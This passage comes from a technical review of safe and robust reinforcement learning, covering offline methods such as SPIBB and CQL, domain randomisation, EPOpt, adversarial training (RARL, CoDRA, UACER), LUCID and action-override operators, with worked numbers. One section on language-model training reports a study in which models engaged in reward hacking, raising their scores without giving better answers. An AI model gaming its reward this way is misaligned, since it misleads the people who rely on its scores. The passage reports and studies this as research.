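r + γ [ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) over poorly known a′ + p × max Q(s′,a′) over well-known a′ ]

where π_b is the baseline and p is its total probability for the well-known actions. Gaskett's β-pessimistic target gives a fixed weight to the worst next action, whereas this one gives the baseline's own weights to the actions that the agent cannot judge.

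Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = [ 4V_max/(1 − γ) ] × √[ (2/N) ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ] − predicted improvement

V_max is the largest possible return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee is very weak at the thresholds they used. For a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a largest return of 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and N = 20, it allows a loss of more than 100 points. N would have to be over 30 million to bring the first term down to 0.1.

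The experiments are more encouraging. On a grid of that size, where moves sometimes did not go as intended, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1 per cent of results. Ordinary learning from the recorded data beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets, because the baseline tried some actions only once or twice. SPIBB almost never fell below the baseline. A robust MDP did worse than ordinary learning because its agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful and the uncertainty sets small, instead of heading for the goal.

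SPIBB is at its greatest disadvantage when the baseline is poor. On random MDPs with a bad baseline and little data, ordinary learning improved faster than SPIBB and was also safer. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. In a helicopter navigation task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions, a standard deep Q-network performed much worse than the baseline, while a network trained with SPIBB's target performed better than the baseline.

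### When the old policy is unknown

Hospital records show which treatments doctors chose, but not the probability of each choice. An agent can estimate these probabilities from the record, but the estimates are least reliable in the rare situations where SPIBB depends on them most. Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, using a small task with a rare transition. SPIBB's success rate fell as the record grew, because rare events began to appear, and recovered only when the record was very large.

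Their alternative assigns zero, the lowest possible value, to any state-action pair whose estimated frequency in the record falls below a threshold. This frequency must reflect how often the old policy reached the state, as well as how often it took the action there. If a route requires ten actions in a row and the old policy took each with probability one half, only about one trip in a thousand reaches the end, even though every action is common in its own state.

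Liu and colleagues proved that their agent comes close to the best policy that stays almost entirely within the well-covered part of the record. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) treats this as the main benefit of pessimism with fixed data. With pessimism, the record needs to cover only one good policy rather than every policy the agent might consider. However, Liu and colleagues' error bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is one million at γ = 0.99.

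### Lowering the value of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, from Kumar and colleagues, does not need to know the old policy or count visits. It adds a term to the usual training objective so that the agent minimises

k × [ average Q under the learned policy − average Q under the recorded actions ] + ½ × (squared error from the Bellman target)

The first average lowers the values of actions that the learned policy favours, and the second raises the values of actions that appear in the record. The weight k sets the strength of the penalty.

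In a one-step task, the result is easy to work out. If the learned policy takes an action with probability π and the record contains it with frequency b, its estimate moves from the average observed reward to

reward − k(π/b − 1)

Suppose the record contains action A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and the learned policy picks each half the time. With k = 1, the estimate for B falls by 4 points and the estimate for A rises by 0.44, so the policy's estimated value, the average of the two, falls by 1.78. Kumar and colleagues chose this form because it puts a lower bound on the value of the policy but not on the value of every action, which makes it less pessimistic than a method that lowers every estimate.

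If b were zero, the formula would give no finite result, so the proof assumes that the record includes every action. In practice, a neural network estimates values for unseen actions from similar ones, and the penalty pushes those estimates down.

CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier methods, especially on records that combined several kinds of behaviour. On several datasets of human demonstrations, it was the only method tested that beat imitating the recorded actions. Implementing it takes fewer than 20 extra lines of code.

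CQL can be too cautious when a record contains a lot of random behaviour. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated running robots, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. This may be because the penalty for copying the expert grows as the expert's share of the record shrinks, even though the expert's actions are just as good. Suppose there are ten actions, the expert always takes the best one, and the rest of the record is random. Under the formula, a policy that copies the expert has a penalty of about 0.1k when 90 per cent of the record comes from the expert, and about 4.3k when only 10 per cent does.

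In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues compared penalties on values with restrictions on the policy, but did not test CQL. The penalties gave better results on average, while the restrictions produced good policies more consistently. A designer who will train one policy and use it for years may therefore prefer a restriction like SPIBB's.

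Scholl and colleagues also found a mistake in the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB, a later version of SPIBB that allows larger changes where the data are better. The proof assumed that the agent's uncertainty cannot grow too quickly from one step to the next. But if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, each state appears about half as often as the action, so the uncertainty about each state is about √2 times as large. This growth exceeds what the proof allows when γ is above 0.71. They repaired the algorithm by also requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline according to the recorded returns.

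### What happens when conditions change

All these guarantees compare policies in one environment. An agent that never updates its policy satisfies every limit on policy change, but it can still fall when a dry floor becomes slippery. Even with a limit on each update, the policy can move far from the original over many updates. If an action's probability starts at 0.05 and grows by a factor of 1.2 at every update, it passes 0.5 after 13 updates. SPIBB avoids this drift because it always refers to the same baseline, but that baseline may be unsafe on the slippery floor.

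Pessimism about actions with little data can even steer an agent away from the ones it needs after conditions change. A car that learns from records of summer driving may give a low value to the gentle braking it will need on ice, because drivers rarely braked that way in summer.

Laroche and colleagues varied the random noise in the helicopter task while keeping the same baseline, and SPIBB still improved on that baseline at high noise levels. However, they collected new training data at each noise level. The experiment therefore shows that SPIBB can improve on a baseline from other conditions, but not that the resulting policy can work in conditions missing from its training data.

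A stronger approach combines the baseline with an uncertainty set. Laroche and colleagues describe a criterion from Petrik and colleagues (2016) that chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement on the baseline across the models in the set. Suppose the baseline scores 50 points under one model and 20 under another, while a new policy scores 45 and 30. An ordinary robust planner chooses the new policy because its worst return is 30 instead of 20. Petrik and colleagues' criterion selects the baseline because the new policy scores 5 points less than the baseline under the first model.

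Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard. Petrik and colleagues proposed an approximation, but it treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exact and relies on a safety test that failed throughout Laroche and colleagues' experiments. SPIBB began as a simpler alternative. Its ideal version maximises the return under the nominal model while requiring the policy to perform at most ζ worse than the baseline under every model in the set. The set covers errors from limited data, so it protects against a later change only if the designer makes the set wide enough to include that change.

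*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studies how pessimism affects performance in new settings. In the test task, a two-joint arm has to touch a central target. The agent trains with the arm's shoulder at four points on a circle, a quarter turn apart, and then has to reach the target from any point on the circle. The best movement from each point is the same except for its rotation.

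They proved that even extreme pessimism does no harm if it respects this symmetry and the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others. For example, subtracting 10 points from every action's score does not change which is best. Mild pessimism can be worse if it varies with the angle, for instance because fewer data were recorded from one side. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks and perfect performance in training, but ordinary networks showed the same pattern over 50 runs. Performance declined as pessimism increased with asymmetric targets, but with symmetric targets it stayed close to optimal once pessimism passed a certain level, even when the pessimism was ten times the maximum return.

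Weltevrede and colleagues had the most success when they explicitly trained the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same state, which requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance. They also drew their new settings from the same distribution as the training settings, so the results do not cover changes such as a worn motor or a hostile opponent.

### Limits in language-model training

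Developers also use these limits when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and the reward may depend on whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as an approximation to a trust region and proposes a method without clipping.

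Clipping limits the relative change in a word's probability. With a setting of 0.2, a word with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its gradient disappears, but a word with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A useful but rare step in an argument therefore takes many updates to become common.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps clipping but adapts it, and takes its theory from the 2015 trust-region bound. It reverses the bound's KL divergence, from KL(old ‖ new) to KL(new ‖ old). The guarantee holds in either direction, but the same change in policy can give a different divergence in each. If a type of answer rises from a probability of 0.01 to 0.10, the divergence is 0.07 in the original direction and 0.14 in the reversed one. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the figures swap. The reversed limit therefore allows smaller increases in the probability of rare answers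 and larger decreases in the probability of common ones. As in TRPO, the bound uses the largest divergence for any prompt, but the algorithm limits only the average.

The 2017 comparison used simulated robots and networks with two layers of 64 units, so it does not settle which kind of limit suits a language model. Some evidence also suggests that staying close to a reference policy early in training can cause trouble later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of preferences between answers, each with a different level of conservatism. They then trained each version further against a reward from three smaller models, while checking its true accuracy on school maths problems.

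The more conservative the first stage had been, the more damage the second stage did through reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers should calibrate conservatism instead of maximising it. The results for the three levels of conservatism fell exactly in the predicted order, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the experiment covered only one main model.

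### Putting caution where the danger is

Excessive caution is also a problem for agents that learn by direct interaction under safety limits. Many use a safety critic, a network that predicts the future harm from an action, such as the number of collisions. A conservative safety critic deliberately overestimates this harm. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, point out that this can make every action look almost equally dangerous, leaving the agent little guidance on how to become safer.

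Their critic is most pessimistic where its predictions are uncertain and the predicted cost is above average. In a task where a simulated car has to press buttons without hitting hazards, an agent using this critic had an average cost of 6.01, against 9.50 for an agent with no safety limit, and earned slightly more reward. Replacing an ordinary conservative critic with this one raised reward from 5.48 to 6.38 but also raised cost from 5.57 to 6.01. In a harder version of the task, the agent with this critic earned more reward than the one with the ordinary critic (7.69 against 6.45) and had a lower cost (6.32 against 6.49). Costs varied by more than 2 points between runs, so the differences in cost between the two critics are too small to show which is safer.

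## Training in varied and hostile simulators, 2016 to 2026

Limiting each policy update cannot prepare an agent for conditions that never occurred in its training. Such conditions are hard to create on a real machine. For example, an engineer who wants to test how a walking robot copes with a worn knee must first wear down the joint. In a simulator, friction, mass and wind are numbers that the designer can change before every attempt.

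Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the policy and the values, made simulators more attractive because it needs far more trial and error than a real robot can safely provide. It also made varied training more necessary, because deep networks are very good at exploiting the regularities of a simulator, whether or not the real machine shares them. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) used TRPO to train three policies for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, one each for torso masses of 3, 6 and 9. Each policy became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the robot fell over when it tried to move forward.

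Solving the robust Bellman equation exactly is impractical because the hopper's state is twelve continuous numbers. Designers instead sample models at random, or train a second network to find models on which the agent performs poorly.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical parameters at the start of each attempt, and the agent maximises its average return over all the draws, not its return in the worst case. The policy becomes robust because the agent does not know the parameters and needs behaviour that works for most of them. If its network has a memory, the agent can also infer the parameters during an attempt and adjust to them.

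In the best-known example, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn. They varied the geometry of the simulated objects, friction, gravity, the delay before an action took effect and the slack in the motors. They also added noise to the observations and disturbances from random neural networks. For the camera system, they varied the lighting, camera positions, materials and backgrounds.

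When trained without this variation, the camera system's network estimated the cube's orientation with an error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With the variation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Choosing the ranges manually took months of tuning, so Akkaya and colleagues automated it. Their algorithm starts from a single environment that matches measurements of the real robot hand, and gives every parameter a lower and an upper limit. From time to time it sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that limit, it widens the range if their average is above an upper threshold and narrows the range if the average is below a lower one.

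The team tested the method on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. The team ran each policy for 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Ranges | Training | Average successes, simulation | Average successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
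| Manual | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic | Longest run, more computing power | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated trials used the manual ranges, which favoured the manual policy, but that policy still did badly on the real hand. This was partly because the ranges came from an earlier project and nobody had retuned them after the hardware changed. A policy from that project averaged 18.8 successes before the change and only 4.0 after it. The main purpose of the automatic method is to avoid such retuning.

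By the end of the longest run, the automatic ranges were at least twice as wide as the manual ones, on a geometric average across parameters. Because the ranges widened as training went on, the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from wider ranges and how much from more practice. In a separate comparison, policies trained with wide fixed ranges from the start learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

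Training the robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. OpenAI reported that the hand solved 60 per cent of scrambles that needed 15 face rotations to undo, but only 20 per cent of the hardest, which needed 26.

### Training on the worst fraction of models

A policy can have a high average return across models and still fail in a few of them. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed, instead maximises the average return over the worst fraction ε of models, a quantity statisticians call the conditional value at risk. At ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst case.

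| Policy | Returns in ten models, highest first | Average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 92, 90, 88, 10 | 86 | 10 |
| B | 84, 83, 82, 82, 81, 80, 80, 79, 78, 71 | 80 | 71 |

Domain randomisation selects A. With ε = 0.1, EPOpt selects B, which scores 6 points less on average but avoids a loss of 61 in the worst model. The policies tie at ε = 0.6, where both average about 78 over their six lowest returns. Unlike Heger's α-value, which ignores the returns in the worst tail, EPOpt averages them, so their size affects its result.

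In each round, EPOpt samples 240 models and runs one attempt in each. It keeps only the fraction of attempts with the lowest returns and updates the policy with those. A low return can come from a difficult model or from bad luck in an easy one, and one attempt per model is not enough to tell which. In practice, EPOpt therefore trains the policy against bad luck as well as difficult models.

Starting with a small ε made learning unstable, because the agent received many penalties for poor attempts and saw few good ones to imitate. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds and their chosen value for the next 100. They varied the hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then tested each policy on a grid of these parameters.

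| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Most of the gain in average return came simply from varying the models. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the average by 5 per cent but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Reducing it further to 0.05 lowered both the average and the 10th percentile, and raised the 5th percentile only very slightly.

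The policy coped with a broad range of torso masses even when every training model had a torso mass of 6 and only the other three parameters varied. The range was broader when mass also varied during training.

EPOpt can also revise its distribution of models after each attempt on the target machine, giving more weight to those that better fit the results. In one test, the target hopper was far from the initial guess, and EPOpt learned a good policy after 11 attempts, whereas learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000. The target was also a simulation, so the test did not include modeling errors that adjusting mass and friction could not correct.

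### Two policies in alternation

A designer who lists the parameters to vary can leave out an important one. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues, avoids the need for such a list by applying forces to the simulated robot. As in Morimoto and Doya's work, the forces represent errors in the model. The method, RARL, trains one neural network as the agent's policy and another as an adversary that sees the same state and chooses the forces. At each step the agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.

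Training proceeds in four steps:

1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays fixed while the agent collects attempts against it and improves through several TRPO updates.
3. The agent's policy stays fixed while the adversary improves in the same way.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 500 times for most tasks.

The designer decides where the adversary may apply force and how much. The limit on force acts like the radius of an uncertainty set. When it is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and when it is very high, the adversary can prevent the agent from ever succeeding. The minimum is over the adversary's moves, which stand in for the models that the designer did not think of.

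Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with each method. The table gives the average return of the best policy when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes in training | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum on a cart | The pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | The torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimming | The centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
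| Hopping | The foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walking | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Caution lowered performance by about 1 per cent in swimming and hopping, but the running and walking robots did 7 to 8 per cent better with it. This may be because the forces pushed those robots into states they would not otherwise have explored.

In the main test, policies trained with standard values controlled robots with a different torso mass, friction coefficient or both. When friction changed, TRPO's returns fell sharply, while RARL's fell less. RARL also did better over the range of masses. When both changed, it had higher returns in most combinations for the hopper and the runner. The swimmer gave no evidence either way, because its task hardly depends on mass or friction.

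The adversary learned to push in the direction of travel when the pendulum was upright and the cart was moving fast, so that the cart had to speed up further to keep the pendulum from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, since the cart could have slowed down.

### How adversarial training goes wrong

Researchers now use RARL and EPOpt mainly as starting points and baselines for newer methods. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) replaced RARL's single adversary with several, because an agent trained against one adversary can learn to counter it and remain weak against others.

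Another weakness is that the adversary's task is usually easier than the agent's. Walking takes hundreds of coordinated steps, but one well-timed push can knock a robot over. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, note that RARL's adversary can converge faster than the agent and then apply forces so large that they dominate training. If the agent falls whatever it does, its returns contain little information about which actions are better.

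Training may never converge, even when the agent and its adversary are evenly matched. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that always plays rock teaches its adversary to play paper, so the agent switches to scissors, the adversary to rock, and so on. Minimax-Q avoids this by solving for the right mix of actions at every state, whereas RARL only updates each player in turn against the other's latest policy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UACER* that this kind of training can be unstable even for linear systems with quadratic costs, which are among the simplest problems in control.

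An agent trained against a weakened adversary learns less about bad conditions, so some researchers instead raise the adversary's strength gradually. QARL begins with an adversary that acts partly at random and makes it more rational during training. In both approaches, the designer must still decide how fast the adversary should improve.

### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

Lee and Lee change the adversary's goal instead. Their method, CoDRA, works with costs, which the agent tries to keep low, and makes the adversary maximise a ratio:

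ratio = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] / E[ |w₀|² + γ|w₁|² + γ²|w₂|² + … ]

Here c is the cost at each step and w is the adversary's force. Suppose pushes of size 1 lead to a cost of 10. Pushes of size 2 have four times the squared size, so they raise the ratio of cost to squared force only if the cost exceeds 40. If the cost reaches only 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5, so this adversary chooses the gentler pushes, while RARL's would choose the harder ones.

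For updates, the algorithm takes the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into a difference. The adversary then moves in the same direction as it would if it were maximising

cost − (current ratio) × (squared disturbance)

This has the same form as Morimoto and Doya's penalty, with the current ratio in place of κ². The designer no longer has to choose κ, although the force is still limited. The agent still minimises its ordinary objective, so the ratio affects the agent only through the forces it meets in training.

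If a task has some cost even without a disturbance, dividing that cost by a tiny disturbance makes the ratio huge, so the adversary can do well by barely disturbing the system. Lee and Lee's algorithm weakens this incentive by adding 1 to the estimates it divides by.

Their harder task was to balance a two-link pendulum on a moving cart. A fall ended the attempt and added a penalty of 10. They trained CoDRA and six other methods with 20 random seeds each, then removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force.

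| Force in the test | CoDRA's cost | Lowest cost of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces in training) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 8 per cent of attempts. The other methods' pendulums fell in 54 to 100 per cent in the main comparison, which did not include training with random forces. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, CoDRA's pendulum fell in 78 per cent of attempts.

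CoDRA lost its advantage on a single pendulum, where a fall did not end the attempt. Its cost without disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for RARL and 0.61 for DDPG, the standard algorithm on which Lee and Lee built all their versions. They suggest that the ratio helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage. This is consistent with the formula. If cost rises no faster than the square of the force, harder pushes do not raise the ratio, so the adversary has little reason to challenge the agent. On the two-link pendulum, a push hard enough to cause a fall can raise the cost much faster than that.

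### Several critics instead of one

Wu and colleagues leave the adversary's goal alone and try to steady the value estimates. In their method, UACER, the agent and the adversary each have several critics. The critics start from different random weights and use different internal functions, so their errors differ. The algorithm combines them as

combined value = average + β × standard deviation

where β starts at 1 and decays towards a small number. If five critics estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the combined value is 11.6 at first and close to 10 later.

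This approach uses optimistic estimates, whereas Kumar and colleagues use low ones for fixed data. Here the agent can test its estimates in the simulator, and the adversary already supplies bad conditions.

Wu and colleagues tested UACER on four simulated tasks with five seeds each. After training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary to find its weaknesses, much as Littman did with his soccer players. In a hopping task, UACER's agent scored 96.6 against its new adversary, and the best earlier method scored 15.2. In a pole swing-up task, UACER scored 334.8, the next best method scored 111.4, and two others scored zero. The scores were much closer in a running task, at 312.6 for UACER and 292.9 for the next best method, with standard errors of 30 and 42.

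The method also made training steadier in three of the four tasks. Its average loss of performance from one evaluation to the next was 17 per cent in the pole task, compared with 36 per cent for QARL. In the running task, however, it was less steady than both RARL and ordinary training.

The convergence proof is weaker than these results because it assumes that each critic is right on average, then treats the average of the critics as exactly right. However long training lasts, the average of K independent critics still has a typical error of about 1/√K times a single critic's, which is about 45 per cent with five critics.

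### Hidden disturbances in a learned simulator

All these methods need a simulator with hand-written physics equations. Nobody has good equations for tasks such as sliding a fried egg off a spatula, and the camera image doesn't show the oil on the spatula. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what a robot will observe after each action, so it can serve as a simulator. It compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state. But it has no explicit friction parameter for a designer to vary.

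*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the spread of the model's predictions instead. If the same push sometimes slides the egg and sometimes flips it, a model trained on both outcomes will predict a range of outcomes, even though it has no information about oil. The paper's method, LUCID, trains a second network to shift each prediction towards the worst outcome within an uncertainty set, while the robot's policy learns to choose actions that remain safe.

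The set has two limits. One is a maximum KL divergence from the original prediction, as in robust planning. The other excludes latent states unlike anything in the training data, because a network can assign high probability to physically impossible events. Seo and Bajcsy set both limits from recorded attempts held out of training. In a test with a simulated car, for example, they found the largest mismatch between prediction and outcome in each of 1,000 attempts and chose a KL limit that covered about 99 per cent of them.

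They could calculate exactly which states were unsafe for the car, and so measure the effect of each limit. The figures below are for random disturbances to the car's position.

| Uncertainty set | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the KL limit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated limits | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the KL limit | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No limit on unfamiliar states | 75.9% | 0.0% |

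Doubling one number made the method reject most of the safe states. In a simulated task, a robot arm tilted one block to slide another onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot could not observe them. An existing policy controlled the arm, and LUCID intervened when it predicted danger. This raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent and cut the failure rate from 54 to 19 per cent. Without the limit on unfamiliar states, the success rate fell to zero and the failure rate was 43 per cent.

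Seo and Bajcsy replayed each of 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings. With LUCID intervening, 77 of the demonstrations avoided failure in all 20 settings, compared with 10 without intervention. The overall success rate was almost the same, at 34 per cent with LUCID and 33 per cent without it, because most of the attempts that LUCID kept from failing ran out of time instead.

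The team tested LUCID on a real robot arm that served fried eggs, and varied the friction by putting different kinds of tape on the spatula. As a safety monitor, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. When it chose among actions that another policy proposed, the success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent.

LUCID's disturbance network is designed to learn faster than the robot's policy, which Seo and Bajcsy say promotes convergence. RARL had trouble when its adversary outpaced the policy, so the limits on what LUCID's disturbance network can do may matter more than how fast it learns. LUCID's protection does not extend beyond the recorded data. If the spatula were far more slippery than any in the recordings, the egg could move in a way that the uncertainty set excludes.

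### Training on one disturbance and testing on another

Gu and colleagues built Robust Gymnasium, a collection of test tasks, partly because researchers tended to design each method for one type of disturbance and test it in their own environment. The team ran ten existing algorithms on some of the tasks. When they added random noise to a running robot's observations or actions, the returns of standard algorithms such as PPO fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell more steeply when the noise appeared only in testing.

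Changing conditions also hurt the performance of specialised methods. OMPO, an algorithm for changing environments, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied, or when the robot's torso and foot lengths changed, than when conditions stayed fixed. However, one algorithm for tasks with safety limits performed better with noise than without it, so some disturbance in training may help.

These comparisons mostly use the same disturbance in training and testing, or none in training, so they provide little evidence about how a method tuned to one disturbance performs under another. Lee and Lee's single-pendulum experiment provides more direct evidence. Each row below shows a different way of training the same basic algorithm, and lower costs are better.

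| Disturbance in training | Cost with no disturbance | Cost under a constant force of 6 | Cost with the worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses (domain randomisation) | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Adversary's forces (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary's forces (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomisation had the lowest cost when the masses changed, but under the sideways force it did much worse than training with no disturbance. Training with random forces did not prepare the agent well even for the sideways force. The random forces changed at every step and tended to cancel out, while the sideways force always pushed the same way, like the modelling errors that Morimoto and Doya described. Costs varied considerably between seeds, so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

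The ranking was different on the two-link pendulum. Training with random forces led to lower costs than domain randomisation in eight of the nine combinations of masses, although only domain randomisation varied the masses during training. CoDRA did better than both in those eight. In the ninth, with a light lower link and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary sometimes took over the agent's actions.

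## When something else chooses the action, 2016 to 2026

In the last of those pendulum tests, an adversary takes over the agent's actions. Agents can also lose control of their actions in real systems, for example when a motor jams, an attacker breaks into the controller, or a human operator presses a stop button. All of these are action overrides, in which the executed action differs from the one the policy chose.

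A single formula covers the simplest cases. If the agent's policy is π, and another controller with policy σ takes over with probability κ, the executed actions follow

executed policy(a|s) = (1 − κ) π(a|s) + κ σ(a|s)

Kakade and Langford's conservative update has the same form, but its designer picks the mixing weight to make learning safer, whereas here the agent cannot choose κ. Methods for this problem differ in what they assume about σ and in whether the agent's values should account for it.

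### Valuing a state by who may be in control

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, had power grids and transport networks in mind, where the failure of a few parts can destabilise the whole system. Their κ-operator values a state by averaging over everyone who might be in control there:

V(s) = Σ_i p(i|s) Σ_a σ_i(a|s) Q(s,a)

Here σ_i is the policy of controller i, and p(i|s) is the probability that controller i chooses the action in state s. The agent is one of the controllers. The learning target is r + γV(s′).

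Suppose there are only two controllers. With probability 1 − κ the agent is in control and takes its best action, so the next state is worth max_a′ Q(s′,a′). With probability κ an attacker is in control and takes the action that is worst for the agent, so the state is worth min_a′ Q(s′,a′). (This κ is a probability, unrelated to the κ in Morimoto and Doya's work.) The target becomes

r + γ [ (1 − κ) max_a′ Q(s′,a′) + κ min_a′ Q(s′,a′) ]

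Klima and colleagues call this rule Q(κ). They cite Gaskett's 2003 paper and describe the two methods as "comparable", but the formulas are identical except that κ replaces β. Their new contribution is the general operator, of which Q(κ) is one example.

The general operator allows controllers that do not aim to harm the agent, such as a broken motor that produces random actions, or an attacker that can have other goals. In the earlier choice between an edge square and an inner square, with κ at 0.02, suppose the four next actions are worth 9, 8, 7 and −100 at the edge and 8, 8, 7 and 7 at the inner square. Against a minimising attacker, the edge is worth 6.82 and the inner square 7.98, so the agent chooses the inner square. If the failures are random, the edge is worth 8.44 and the inner square 7.99, so the agent chooses the edge. If it treated the random failures as an attack, it would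 choose the inner square and lose 0.45 in expected value.

The probabilities can also vary by state, unlike Gaskett's single β. Klima and colleagues assume that the agent knows them at least approximately, which lets it learn a robust policy without experiencing an attack.

For two agents that share one reward and one table of values, with actions a₁ and a₂, an attack hits at most one agent at a time:

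V(s) = (1 − κ) max_a₁ max_a₂ Q + (κ/2) min_a₁ max_a₂ Q + (κ/2) min_a₂ max_a₁ Q

Klima and colleagues describe the attacker as moving last, but the formula, "min_a₁ max_a₂", is less cautious because it lets the healthy agent pick a₂ after the attacker has fixed a₁. If two agents earn 10 points for turning the same way and nothing otherwise, the formula gives 10, because the healthy agent can copy the attacked one. An attacker who moved last would hold them to zero.

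Klima and colleagues also proved that Q(κ) converges. For a fixed κ, it settles at a unique set of robust values, provided that γ is below 1, the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. If κ shrinks to zero, the values approach those of ordinary Q-learning. The proof for fixed κ also covers the two-agent version and Expected Sarsa(κ), a relative of Sarsa that replaces the maximum with the average value of the agent's own next action. For Expected Sarsa(κ), the proof also requires a fixed exploration rate. It is an open question whether the algorithm converges when exploration fades but κ stays fixed.

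### Cliffs and puddles

Klima and colleagues tested both rules on the cliff walk and on a "puddle world", where one agent moves a robot up or down and another moves the same robot left or right. The rewards and exploration rate were those of the earlier cliff walk, with puddles in place of the cliff. The experiments used no discounting, so they fall outside the conditions of the convergence proof.

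In the first set of tests, κ was 0.1 and the environment either carried out every action, replaced 10 per cent of actions with random ones, or replaced 10 per cent with the worst action. Over the first 100 attempts, averaged over 300 trials, the κ rules collected more reward than Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa, especially under attack. Over 100,000 attempts, they still beat Q-learning and Sarsa but no longer consistently beat Expected Sarsa.

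In the second set, each rule trained for 100,000 attempts without attacks and then faced 50,000 attempts with them. The chance of an attack in each state ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and κ was set to the same value. On the cliff, the κ rules sometimes did no better than Sarsa or Expected Sarsa. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the grid, which has few safe routes, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. The grid has ten dangerous squares and avoiding them takes only two extra moves, so the higher route is better once the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.002. Above that level, a careful agent has only two rows to choose between, and Sarsa tends to use those rows too.

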